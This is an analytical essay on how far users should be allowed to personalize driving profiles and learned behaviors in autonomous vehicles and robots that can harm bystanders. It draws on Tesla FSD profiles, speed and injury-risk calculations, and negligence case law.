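# How far users may personalize the behavior of autonomous vehicles and robots that can harm others

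## Personalized machines and the people around them

Personalizing a car or robot means changing how it behaves to suit one user, either through a setting the user chooses or through learning. Drivers have long adjusted seats and mirrors, but newer settings change how fast a car travels, how closely it follows the vehicle ahead, and how readily it changes lanes. Suppose a driver on a city street selects a faster driving profile, a named group of settings that changes all three together. The driver may arrive a minute or two sooner, but a cyclist on the same street bears part of the added risk without benefiting or having a say in the choice.

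The cyclist is a third party, meaning someone the machine can harm who did not choose it or its settings. Pedestrians, drivers in the next lane, and dinner guests seated near a robot carrying hot pans are also third parties.

The added risk can be substantial. In *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, the columnist Magid describes taking a Tesla past a school during school hours, after checking that no children were nearby. On the Standard profile, the car passed the school at 30 mph while its screen showed a limit of 20 mph. A car at 30 mph has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it has at 20 mph and needs roughly 2.25 times the distance to stop after the brakes engage. One drive cannot establish how often this happens, but Standard was the middle of five profiles, and its name doesn't suggest fast driving.

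### Menus, dials and learned habits

Tesla offers a fixed set of driving profiles in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is software that steers, accelerates and brakes on most kinds of road while the driver watches. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of the Model S owner's manual lists five. Sloth stays under the speed limit, Chill keeps to slower lanes and rarely leaves them, Standard goes with the flow of traffic, Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster than Hurry and changes lanes even more. Tesla put these definitions in the manual only around the start of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). The profiles available also differ by country. When the Australian site The Driven tried the software in June 2026, it found four profiles and no Mad Max.

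Sloth is the default profile in that manual. Once a driver picks another, the car stores it and starts with it next time, which makes it a standing preference, a choice the user makes once and the machine keeps applying. But Tesla can change how the chosen profile behaves through a software update. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report on complaints from owners, describes profiles whose behavior shifts from one update to the next, so that some owners find Standard too fast while others find Mad Max driving below the limit.

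Another complaint is that each profile bundles speed with driving style. A driver cannot combine Hurry's lane changes with Chill's speed, and many of the owners in that report think a profile should set the driving style and leave the speed to the driver.

In another edition of the manual, the counterpart to the page on profiles is Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. It describes a continuous setting called Speed Offset, which lets the user set a maximum speed as a fixed percentage above whatever speed limit the car detects. With an offset of 10 percent, the ceiling is 55 km/h on a 50 km/h street and 110 km/h where the limit is 100, though the car may drive slower. Earlier versions of FSD generally let owners set a maximum speed, but Tesla removed that control with version 14 in 2025. IT之家 reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has called the control an "anti-pattern",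 an engineering term for a popular solution that makes things worse. In a post that Magid reprints, Phil Duan, another Tesla engineer, wrote that with FSD "almost all user inputs are considered errors."

Instead of offering a menu or a dial, a machine can learn its behavior from its user. Ordinary cars already do this to a modest extent. Kia's *Based on driving style*, a page of its owner's manual, describes a cruise control that copies the driver's following distance, acceleration and reaction speed, and that learns only while the driver is driving manually. Hyundai announced a similar system in 2019 and, according to Gardner Web's *Hyundai Touts AI-Based Cruise Control*, said it had programmed the system not to learn unsafe habits. Hyundai is more guarded in *SCC Settings*, part of its current manual, where it warns that following too closely at high speed may end in a serious collision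 and states that it is not responsible for accidents the driver causes.

More ambitious versions are arriving. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, sells a system that obeys spoken commands such as "speed up" and remembers what speed to set on particular stretches of road, according to 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches*. In July 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told an owner whose car kept leaving the fast lane too early that Tesla's cars would start to remember each person's interventions and adjust to individual preferences. 快科技's *马斯克：特斯拉FSD会模仿你的驾驶风格 越开越像自己开* (2026) suggests how this might work for parking. The software would learn several ways of doing the same maneuver, track what the owner usually does, and pick the closest match. Tesla had not published a method or a date. 赵 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好*, points out that the company had also not explained whether two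 people sharing a car would get separate preferences. It was also unclear how Tesla would reconcile individual taste with safety rules.

This kind of learning can be quick. In *RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a driving agent in a highway simulator received step-by-step human feedback and adopted a "Sporty" style within about 20 decisions. The design allows this adaptation only in low-risk situations.

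### How a machine learns a preference

Preference learning uses demonstrations, corrections or choices between examples to infer what a user wants. Kia's cruise control learns from demonstrations, and Musk's promise concerns corrections. Choices between examples are the easiest of the three to follow in a written explanation.

Say the car shows its user recordings of two lane changes. Lane change A saves 4 seconds and leaves the driver behind with a time gap of 1 second. (A time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed.) Lane change B saves no time and leaves that driver 2 seconds. The software gives each a score:

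score = (weight on time × seconds saved) + (weight on gap × gap in seconds)

If the weights start at 0.2 for time and 1 for the gap, A scores 1.8 and B scores 2.0, so the software would have chosen B. The user prefers A. To match that preference, the software has to raise the weight on time above 0.25. It chooses 0.3, which raises A's score to 2.2 and reflects that the user is in slightly more of a hurry than the starting weights assumed. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) describes the general aim as finding weights under which every example the user preferred scores higher than the one the user passed over.

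The new weights can produce bad choices in situations the user never judged. Consider a lane change that saves 6 seconds but leaves a gap of only 0.3 seconds to the car behind, about 8 meters at 100 km/h. It scored 1.5 under the old weights and ranked below B, but it scores 2.1 under the new ones and ranks above it. The user approved a gap of 1 second, yet the software now accepts less than a third of that, and nobody asked the driver behind. A real system has many more terms in its score and may not simply add them up, but any score in which saving time can make up for a smaller gap can produce this result unless something prevents it. A hard constraint, meaning a limit the software must keep to however strongly the user prefers otherwise, would prevent it. Karagulle and colleagues note that drivers sometimes prefer to roll through a stop sign, which is illegal, and that software that follows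 preferences alone may learn to do the same.

Researchers are also combining learned personalization with settings the user can adjust. *STAGE* (2026) uses pairwise comparisons to place a user's driving style on a continuous scale, and the user can then enter a different value to change how the car drives. *Drive My Way* (2026) separates long-term preferences from short-term instructions, since a usually calm driver may be late for a train. To test how the system responded to instructions, evaluators scored its driving from 0 to 10 on how well it followed the instruction, on efficiency, comfort and smoothness, and on perceived safety. It outperformed two earlier systems. These criteria are sensible for judging a ride, but the scores are evaluators' impressions, and perceived safety may differ a good deal from how much room the car actually gave a cyclist.

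### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The most important division here is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, a driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human remains the driver and must supervise it. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system does all the driving while engaged. A person must still take over at Level 3 when the system signals. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within its set conditions, such as a mapped part of one city, and a Level 5 system wouldn't need one anywhere.

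Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system. Tesla tells owners in the manual that "You are driving Model S at all times", and adds on a support page also called *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that the features do not "replace you as the driver". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, in response to German objections that the old name was misleading. Tesla still uses the old name in the United States.

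The levels are engineering categories, but they usually match who counts as the driver under each country's law. Whether the user is the driver determines whether a setting is a driving decision or a request. The owner of a supervised Tesla pays the speeding ticket even when the software picked the speed, so choosing a profile is part of how that person drives. Asking a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, to go faster is like asking a cab driver to speed up, which a good driver sometimes refuses to do. 赵 expects robotaxi passengers to want their preferences for comfort, routes and stopping points remembered, and none of those requires the passenger to be in charge of the car.

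Three bodies of law bear on such choices. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Its usual test, the reasonable-person standard, compares what someone did with what a reasonably careful person would have done, so having tried one's best is no excuse. Traffic regulation sets rules in advance, such as speed limits and duties to yield, which police can enforce even when nobody is hurt. Related rules govern the vehicle itself. Many countries require type approval, which is official certification that a model meets the regulations, before it can be sold. Product liability holds manufacturers responsible for harm that their defective products cause. A driving profile could count as a design defect, a flaw in the intended design that makes the product unreasonably unsafe, even if every car follows the profile exactly as the engineers planned.

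### What users gain

Personalization has practical value because people differ in how much braking and cornering they like, and some of these differences are medical. Passengers get carsick more easily than drivers, partly because they cannot anticipate the next movement, and a person who hands the driving to software becomes a passenger in this respect. Some people may be able to use the car only if it accelerates gently and takes wider, slower turns. A rider with a spinal injury or weak balance may need softer stops. A wheelchair user may need the car to wait longer and to pull up where the curb drops.

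Most of these needs call for a gentler machine, which also benefits people nearby. It is less clear what healthy drivers want. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites two studies supporting the view that drivers like a car that drives as they do, and two others that found all drivers prefer a more defensive style than their own. If the second pair is right, a cruise control that copies its owner's habits exposes other road users to hastier driving than even the owner wants. The paper proposes learning from how drivers respond while the system is running.

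The measured gains in comfort from personalized driving are modest so far. *Designing The Drive* (2025) summarizes a simulator study of trust in which every participant tried manual driving, a standard automated style and a personalized one. Comfort was 4.6 for the standard style and 5 for the personalized style, against a baseline of 3.63, and the paper reports no difference between the two automated styles. One study does not settle the matter, but it is a reason to ask for evidence when a maker defends a risky setting on grounds of comfort.

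Greater willingness to use the system is the most important benefit in this debate, because third parties may share in it. A driver who finds the car's manner irritating, or does not trust it, switches it off. I-CAR's *Hyundai To Incorporate Smart Cruise Control In Future Vehicles* (2019) reports that Hyundai promoted learned cruise control partly because a familiar driving style would make people less reluctant to turn it on. Where the machine drives more safely than its owner, a cyclist is better off with it on, even at a setting somewhat brisker than ideal. Tesla claims seven times fewer major and minor collisions with FSD engaged than without it. That figure is Tesla's own and combines all the driving profiles, so it might support using FSD on the Chill profile but not on Mad Max.

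Refusing users a choice can also put other people at risk. An impatient driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator, and the override lasts until they release it. Tesla warns that during this time the system may not brake for obstacles and may fail to yield to pedestrians. A car so slow that its driver does this every few minutes could be more dangerous to people outside than one with a slightly faster setting and its braking intact. How often drivers would do this is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a school street and a motorway.

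A good deal of what owners want does little or no harm to others. Musk said in June 2026 that parking at the destination was "by far the biggest reason" drivers intervened with FSD (Tesla North, *Tesla FSD Will Soon Remember Your Parking Preferences, Says Musk*, 2026), and few strangers have a stake in whether a car enters its own garage nose first. Speed past a school does affect others, so it is a natural candidate for a shared safety norm, a limit that applies to every user, whether it comes from law, a technical standard or the maker. It is less clear whether users or shared norms should determine following distances, lane changes, the room a car leaves a cyclist and the pace of a robot in a crowded kitchen.

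## Sorting settings by who bears the risk

Following distances and lane changes are hard to sort partly because each involves more than one choice. A driver who asks for more assertive lane changes may want the car to change lanes more often or to accept smaller openings. Frequent lane changes do little harm to other people if the openings are large, but a small opening endangers whoever is coming up behind. So before classifying a setting, it helps to list the separate things the machine will do differently, then ask four questions about each.

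1. Who could this change hurt?
2. Did those people agree to it, and could they have refused?
3. How bad is the worst plausible harm, and does it heal?
4. Does the effect grow when many users choose the same thing?

If changing a setting can hurt only the user, or people who agreed to the change, the user decides, even if the harm could be serious. If it can hurt others slightly and temporarily, the user still decides, unless the effect builds up across many users. If it can do lasting harm to people who never agreed, the user may choose only settings on the safe side of a limit that applies to everyone. Occasionally that limit leaves only one option, such as stopping at a stop sign.

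An adult passenger who knows the car is on a hurried profile, and can ask for a calmer one, has meaningfully consented to the risk. A child in the back seat has not, and neither has a dinner guest who doesn't know that the host sped up the robot carrying the hot pans. Pedestrians don't consent to a driver's profile by going outdoors, and they can't find out which one an approaching car is using.

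The question about many users is meant to identify settings that look harmless when considered one car at a time. A single driver who cuts through a residential street to avoid a traffic light hardly bothers anyone, but a navigation system that offers the same shortcut to a thousand drivers a day noticeably changes the street for the people who live there.

| Setting | Who bears the risk | Did they agree? | Worst plausible harm | If many choose alike | Who decides |
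|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat position | The user | Yes | Discomfort, or worse injuries in a crash | No change | The user |
| Route | The user, and residents of side streets | Residents did not | Noise, delay, some crash risk | Grows a lot | The user, with limits on shortcuts |
| Cornering comfort | The user and passengers | Adults usually | Carsickness | Little change | The user, well within the tires' grip |
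| Time gap | People in the car ahead and in cars behind | No | Serious injury or death | Crashes spread to more cars | The user, above a shared minimum |
| Speed | Everyone nearby, above all people on foot or on bicycles | No | Death | Grows | The user may go slower, under a shared maximum |
| Lane-change assertiveness | Drivers and motorcyclists in the next lane | No | Serious injury or death | More sudden braking | The user for how often, a shared norm for how close |
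| Yielding to pedestrians | Pedestrians | No | Death | Crossings become hard to use | A shared norm, though the user may add patience |
| Stopping at signs | Cross traffic and pedestrians | No | Death | Others can no longer rely on the sign | A shared norm |

Who bears the risk of a setting can change with the machine. Reclining the seat fully in a robotaxi affects only the rider. In a car with a driver assistance system, the driver has to watch the road, so reclining that far endangers people outside.

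### What ten kilometers an hour does

Speed shows most clearly how a small gain for the user can become a large loss for someone else. A car's stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes engage and the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car traveling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a reaction time of 1 second covers 13.9 meters before it starts braking. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is a hard stop on a dry road, it covers another 13.8 meters while braking. It therefore stops just in front of a pedestrian who is about 27.7 meters away.

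At 60 km/h the car travels 16.7 meters before it starts to brake. That leaves 11 meters, but it needs 19.8 to stop. It hits the pedestrian at the square root of 16.67² − 2 × 7 × 11, or about 11.1 m/s (40 km/h). At 50 km/h it would have narrowly missed the pedestrian.

A computer's faster reactions don't solve this. If the reaction takes half a second, both cars stop sooner, but the faster one still passes the slower one's stopping point at about 37 km/h. Differences smaller than 10 km/h also matter. With Tesla's Speed Offset at 10 percent, a car doing 55 km/h on a 50 km/h street would reach the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. On the school street where Magid's car did 30 mph instead of 20, the slower car would stop in 14.7 meters, while the faster one would barely have begun to brake and would pass that point at more than 28 mph.

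What a 40 km/h impact does to a person depends on age, luck and the shape of the vehicle. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analyzed 202 American crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or older. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, so they reweighted the sample to match national figures. With the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle's hood at the sample's averages, their formula for serious or fatal injury is

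risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091 × (impact speed − 42.79)))

with speed in km/h. At 40 km/h this gives 33 percent. At 28 km/h, the speed in the Speed Offset example, it gives 14 percent. "Serious" here means at least 3 on a medical scale that runs from 0 to 6, for instance a broken bone that comes through the skin.

The risk also depends heavily on the vehicle. At the same 40 km/h, the full formula gives about 26 percent for a car of median height and 52 percent for a median pickup truck, which strikes people higher on the body. A speed setting tested on a sedan therefore puts pedestrians at greater risk when it is installed in a truck.

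The risk of death is less certain. Monfort and Mueller's curve gives a 2.6 percent risk at 40 km/h, but they report that an earlier American curve, based on crashes from the 1990s, reached 10 percent at 39 km/h. The two curves converge at higher speeds. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary from the insurers' research institute where both work, gives a 1 percent risk of death at 20 mph, 19 percent at 35 mph and more than 80 percent at 50 mph.

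Extra speed also matters when neither car can stop in time, because the risk of death rises more steeply at higher impact speeds. If the pedestrian is 20 meters away instead of 27.7, the car that was traveling at 50 km/h hits at 37 km/h, with about a 2 percent risk of death, while the car that was traveling at 60 km/h hits at 55 km/h, with a risk of about 14 percent.

Road safety researchers often treat a 10 percent risk of serious injury as the limit of a safe impact. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, pedestrians reached that risk at 24 km/h. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a British report that uses the same benchmark, recommends a maximum of 10 mph where there are especially many people on foot or on two wheels. Autoliv, an airbag and seat belt maker, puts the 10 percent point at 25 km/h when a car hits a pedestrian and at 55 km/h when two cars collide head-on.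 At 40 km/h, the person who chose the speed is therefore well below the 10 percent risk in a head-on crash, while a pedestrian hit at that speed is well above it.

The imbalance can also appear between cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which Fords using driver assistance hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph. Three people in the struck cars died, while the two Ford drivers, both of whom were distracted, had minor injuries. Ford also lets drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph over the limit, but the investigators did not establish that either driver was using that setting, so the crashes are not evidence of its effect.

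### From one driver to all of them

A single emergency stop says nothing about how often emergencies happen. For that, researchers compare crash records before and after traffic speeds up or slows down. The best-known rule comes from Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*:

crashes after = crashes before × (new average speed ÷ old average speed)^exponent

Nilsson derived the exponents relating speed to crashes from physics: 2 for all crashes with injuries, 3 for those with serious or fatal injuries, and 4 for fatal ones. A 1 percent increase in speed therefore means about 4 percent more fatal crashes.

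Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, found that speed matters more than before, even though cars have improved since then. Using studies with data from after 2000, they fitted a power model and estimated an exponent of 3.9 for injury crashes and 5.5 for the number of deaths. If every driver used a 10 percent offset and average speed rose by the full 10 percent, injury crashes would increase by about 45 percent and deaths by about 69 percent. They also fitted a second model, in which the effect depends on the number of km/h added instead of the percentage. In that model, adding 10 km/h multiplies deaths by about 2.2 from any starting speed, while the power model gives 2.7 for a rise from 50 to 60 km/h.

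These numbers are less precise than they look. The estimate for deaths is based on 18 results, and individual studies of roads with an initial traffic speed of around 55 km/h produced exponents from 1.4 to 10.3. I would not trust the second digit of any forecast for a city street, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

Elvik and colleagues suggest that better brakes and stability control may have made speed matter more, because a modern car can narrowly avoid a crash at 50 km/h that it cannot avoid at 55.

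They also reanalyzed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars that crashed with those of other cars. The curve for a single driver's speed had the same shape as the curve for overall traffic, though the effect was perhaps slightly weaker. The studies did not account for differences between drivers, and people who drive fast may be riskier in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a fast setting does harm even when only one person uses it. A maker that ships the setting as a default, or raises it in a software update, extends that harm to a whole fleet.

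### What a profile's name hides

Driving profiles are hard to sort this way because a single profile, such as Tesla's Hurry, changes several settings in the table at once. If a regulator or manufacturer has to judge the profile as a whole, rejecting it for its most dangerous setting also removes harmless preferences, but approving it for what most owners like allows the dangerous setting too. Owners' satisfaction is weak evidence for approving a profile, because what they enjoy about Hurry may be the dangerous part, such as its lane changes.

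A system that learns a user's preferences can recreate the bundle even without a label. In the earlier lane-change example, the user who preferred A may never have noticed the smaller gap, and the software could not detect whether they had. A system that reduces a person's driving style to a single number has the same problem if that number controls both smoothness and following distance.

Makers could keep the convenience of a short menu while using the same values in every profile for the settings that can harm others. All profiles would share a maximum speed for the street, a minimum gap and a way of yielding. They would differ in how gently the car accelerates, how it takes corners and how often it changes lanes. The profiles would feel more alike, and owners who chose Mad Max for its speed would be disappointed.

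### Too close and too cautious

A shared maximum works for speed because the danger lies mostly in going too fast, but the time gap between cars is less simple. If the car ahead brakes hard and the car behind brakes equally hard 1 second later, the gap must be at least 1 second to avoid a collision. But *Tailgating*, a University of Adelaide report, gives 0.5 to 1 second as typical on busy motorways, and *How do drivers avoid crashes* found gaps under 1 second in about 15 percent of 64 hours of recorded driving.

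Automotive Fleet reports figures from DriveCam, a company that reviews vehicle recordings. Drivers hit the vehicle ahead almost three times as often in incidents where their gap was under 2 seconds as in incidents where it was longer. This is a vendor's count, not a controlled study, but it is consistent with a shorter gap leaving less time to brake. The people in the car ahead can do little to protect themselves, and rear-end crashes are more likely than other kinds to involve additional vehicles.

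Excessive caution can endanger people too. A car that leaves a very long gap, or drives very slowly on a rural road, may tempt an impatient driver behind it to overtake badly. The evidence for this is indirect. Elvik (2014), in *Speed and road safety*, concluded that accidents are more common where speeds vary more, but that researchers could not yet express the relationship mathematically. This pattern doesn't show that the slow cars cause the accidents, and a driver who overtakes badly has also chosen to do so.

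Needless braking is a more direct danger. Ford designed the cruise control in the cars the NTSB investigated not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The company told investigators that false alarms could make the car brake suddenly and affect the traffic around it. Sudden braking is a real concern for the people behind, but the design that protected them left third parties ahead with less protection. Both fatal crashes involved stationary vehicles and speeds above 65 mph.

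For settings like these, the four questions need to be asked in both directions. The time gap should probably have a firm minimum, with free choice above it and some way of letting faster traffic past. It doesn't need an equally strict maximum, because a car keeping a long gap can move to a slower lane or pull over when a queue forms, whereas a car that is already too close has no comparable remedy once the driver ahead brakes.

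### If all driving imposes risk

Someone who favors wide user choice can object that this reasoning would forbid driving altogether. Even the calmest driving profile puts strangers at some risk, so risk to third parties cannot by itself rule out a setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on risk describes the same difficulty for rights-based moral theories. If a person's right not to be killed prohibited every action that slightly raised their chance of death, nobody could drive in that person's town. Requiring everyone's consent doesn't help, because any resident could then veto all traffic.

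The objection is correct but incomplete, and the usual reply is to distinguish between kinds of risk. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher separates risks that people impose on each other roughly equally from risks that run mainly one way. Two planes flying near each other create a mutual risk of collision, while a plane flying over a house endangers a homeowner who poses no comparable risk to the pilot. Fletcher writes of mutual risks, "If we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving." Negligent driving exceeds that shared risk, so the person it injures has a claim.

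A faster profile fits this distinction fairly well. The pedestrian accepts ordinary traffic and gets benefits in return, such as deliveries, buses and the freedom to drive another day. The extra 10 km/h saves the user at most a minute over 5 kilometers and gives the pedestrian nothing. The encyclopedia's article proposes a similar test, under which a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of exchange that benefits the person exposed.

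One difficulty is that Fletcher is explaining who should receive compensation, and says explicitly that a right to compensation need not include a right to stop the activity. A defender of Mad Max could accept all of this and offer to pay for any damage. That offer is reasonable for a dented door but poor for a death, which is why the procedure includes the question of whether the harm heals.

The other difficulty is that one-sided risks can become mutual if enough people impose them. Fletcher himself notes that negligent drivers may create reciprocal risks among themselves. If every driver chose Hurry, no driver could complain of unequal treatment by the others, but all would be in more danger. Pedestrians could still complain, but a theory based only on reciprocity seems unable to explain what is wrong with the extra danger drivers impose on each other.

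Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects reciprocity as the basis of liability and argues that two considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. For speed, these lead to the same answer more directly. The user can avoid the added risk by choosing another profile. The pedestrian can do much less, partly because people misjudge how fast a speeding car is approaching (Global Road Safety Facility, *Speed Fact sheet*, 2023). Both considerations still apply when everyone speeds, since each driver could have slowed down.

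The choice between these theories matters more for following distance. If the standard is what drivers usually do, a gap of 0.7 seconds on a busy motorway is an ordinary risk that drivers impose on each other, and a car that learned it from its owner would add nothing unusual. But Fletcher's own principle gives each person as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Drivers could all leave 2 seconds and would all be safer, so under that principle a short gap is not an acceptable setting just because it is common.

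## What the reasonable-person standard allows a user to choose

Courts had to decide whether common practice excuses a risk long before cars could drive themselves. In March 1928, two tugs, each towing three coal barges up the American east coast, passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather. Four other tows had stopped there, at least three of them after receiving a weather report. The captains of the two tugs heard no forecast because their personal radios, the only ones on board, did not work. A gale struck the next day, and each tug lost a barge.

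In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking radio receivers, although only one towing company routinely supplied them. He accepted that prudent practice is usually common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A driver who follows 0.7 seconds behind the car ahead can show that many others do the same, and the jury may then accept that or decide that they all follow too closely.

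A court would judge a supervising driver's choice of profile under the same law, whatever the maker's own liability.

### Best judgment is not enough

The leading case on personal judgment is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837. Menlove had stacked hay near the edge of his land, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire. He had insurance on his own stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it." He made a chimney through the hay as a precaution, but the stack caught fire, and the flames spread through his barn and stables to Vaughan's cottages.

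Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. Chief Justice Tindal replied that this would be "so vague a line as to afford no rule at all", because people's judgment varies as much as the length of their feet. He said Menlove's conduct should be compared with that of a man of ordinary prudence.

Menlove's lawyer argued that the case was about limited intelligence, but the evidence points at least as much to a willingness to take risks. Menlove had heard the warnings and took the risk anyway, with insurance covering part of his own loss. One of the judges thought his remark that he would "chance it" showed that he had the insurance in mind. Someone who picks the fastest driving profile in a car with good airbags takes a similar risk, since much of the possible loss falls on other people.

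Lack of skill is no excuse either. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, even though she may well have been doing her best. According to e-lawresources' *Nettleship v Weston*, Mrs. Weston was having a lesson from a friend when she panicked on a bend, mounted the pavement and hit a lamp post, fracturing her friend's knee.

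For a while, Australian courts applied a softer rule, under which a learner owed a supervising passenger only the care of an inexperienced driver. The High Court of Australia abolished that rule in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). Chief Justice Gleeson noted that four judges had applied it to the same accident and reached four different results. He also listed personal attributes that don't change the general standard, including age, skill, alertness, health and aspects of temperament. A taste for brisk driving is an aspect of temperament, so it wouldn't change the standard either.

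The reasonable-person standard leaves the user more than one lawful way to drive, because it sets only a minimum and reasonable people differ above it. One careful driver leaves 2 seconds to the car ahead and another leaves 4. One changes lanes to pass a truck and another waits behind it. A court would have no reason to call any of them negligent. Circumstances also count. A parent taking an injured child to hospital has a reason to hurry that anyone would recognize and that a merely impatient commuter lacks.

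### Putting a price on hurry

Judge Hand later suggested a way to work out where the minimum lies. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had left 21 hours earlier and nobody knew it was leaking. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Care is lacking when

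B < P × L

Suppose a user is choosing between 60 and 70 mph for a 20-mile drive. The trip takes 20 minutes at 60 and 17.1 at 70, so driving slower adds 2.9 minutes. At $20 an hour, the burden of this precaution, B, is about $0.95. If the loss, L, is one death, valued at $10 million, the burden equals the expected loss when driving at 70 adds a risk of death of 0.95 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 1 in 10.5 million. If it adds more than that, driving at 70 is negligent.

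The United States had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, or about 1 death per 4.2 million trips of this length. At that rate, the extra speed fails the test if it raises the risk by more than about 40 percent (43 percent if the base rate is 1.1). The exponents in the previous section suggest a much larger increase. Going from 60 to 70 mph raises fatal crashes by 85 percent under Nilsson's rule and deaths by 133 percent under the newer estimate by Elvik and colleagues, although both describe the average speed of traffic, not one driver's speed.

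This result depends on the inputs. The national death rate covers every kind of road, and a good motorway is safer than average. Some of the people who die are also the drivers who chose the speed. If the road has half the average death rate and half of the remaining risk falls on the user, the threshold rises to about 159 percent, and the extra speed passes. Other changes would count against the user. The example ignores injuries and damage, and injuries can be very expensive. The passenger in the Australian case had damages of A$9.56 million. Using the US Department of Transportation's 2023 value of a life, $13.2 million, would lower the original threshold to about 30 percent.

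Hand put no numbers into his formula, and courts seldom do. The formula serves here mainly to show where a user's personal taste for risk would enter. A user who hates slow driving might value time at $200 an hour. B would then be about $9.50, and the same calculation would excuse a fivefold increase in the risk of death. Under the reasonable-person standard, the court considers what the delay would cost an ordinary person in that situation, not the value the user places on it.

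*Personalizing Negligence Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2016) cites Gregory Keating's argument that the law cannot trade one person's severe injury against a trivial precaution by another. On that view, saving three minutes does not give a user adequate reason to add a real risk of killing someone, even when the value of the time saved exceeds the expected harm. But driving at 60 mph also adds risk compared with driving at 50, so Keating's principle needs some account of which gains are trivial.

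### When a statute has already decided

Often a legislature has already done the weighing for the court. In most American states, someone who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is automatically negligent if the statute aims to prevent that kind of accident and the victim is among the people it protects. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) to a man who drove a buggy after dark without the lights the law required. Some states instead presume negligence but let the driver rebut it, or treat the violation only as evidence of negligence.

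A user who sets a car to exceed the speed limit has therefore mostly lost the argument about reasonableness before any accident happens. The injured person must still prove that the speed contributed to the harm. The pedestrian in the earlier stopping-distance example could easily prove this, because the slower car would have missed them.

Obeying the statute is not a complete defense, because driving at a 50 km/h limit may be far too fast in fog. In the tugboat case, Hand found that a statute on radio transmitters, which ships need in order to call for help, had no bearing on whether a tug should carry a receiver for weather reports.

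### Accepting risk for oneself

The same law is much less strict about danger to the user. Someone who drives hard on an empty private track wrongs nobody, though that choice may reduce the damages they can recover if another person then injures them. In Carroll Towing, for example, the court left the careless owner of the barge that sank to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

An adult passenger's consent may make a hurried driving profile fair to that passenger, but it doesn't end the passenger's right to sue. In *Nettleship v. Weston*, a learner driver argued that her friend had accepted the danger by getting in the car with her. The court replied that neither knowing of a risk nor being willing to run it is enough, and that the injured person must have agreed, at least by implication, to waive any claim. Her friend had checked beforehand that her insurance covered passengers, which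 suggests he had not agreed to this. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 goes further and prevents drivers from using a passenger's acceptance of risk as a defense where motor insurance is compulsory.

No agreement between the user, the passengers and the maker can waive a pedestrian's claim.

Avihay Dorfman argues in *Negligence and Accommodation* (2017) that courts hold defendants, such as drivers, to a fixed standard but generally judge plaintiffs, such as injured pedestrians, by their own capacities, so the victim's capacities determine how much care the defendant owes. A deaf person, for instance, doesn't have to listen for a train before crossing the tracks. A driving profile is therefore not careful enough if its way of yielding works only with alert, agile adults.

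### The case for a "reasonable you"

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat think courts should give up much of the uniformity of the reasonable-person standard. They would replace the reasonable person with a "reasonable you", a standard based on what a court can learn about one individual. They imagine a 65-year-old driving at 35 mph when a child runs into the street after a ball. Today a court would ask whether that speed was reasonable for an average driver. Under their proposal, the court would consider this driver's record, reactions and habits, and might find 35 mph negligent for him but acceptable for someone with faster reflexes.

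Personalized standards of care can be based on differences in risk or in skill. A driver with poor eyesight is more dangerous than others at the same speed, so risk-based personalization would require that driver to go slower. Skill here means how effectively a person can take precautions. If a safety device works well only when used by people who are good with technology, skill-based personalization might require them to use it and excuse everyone else.

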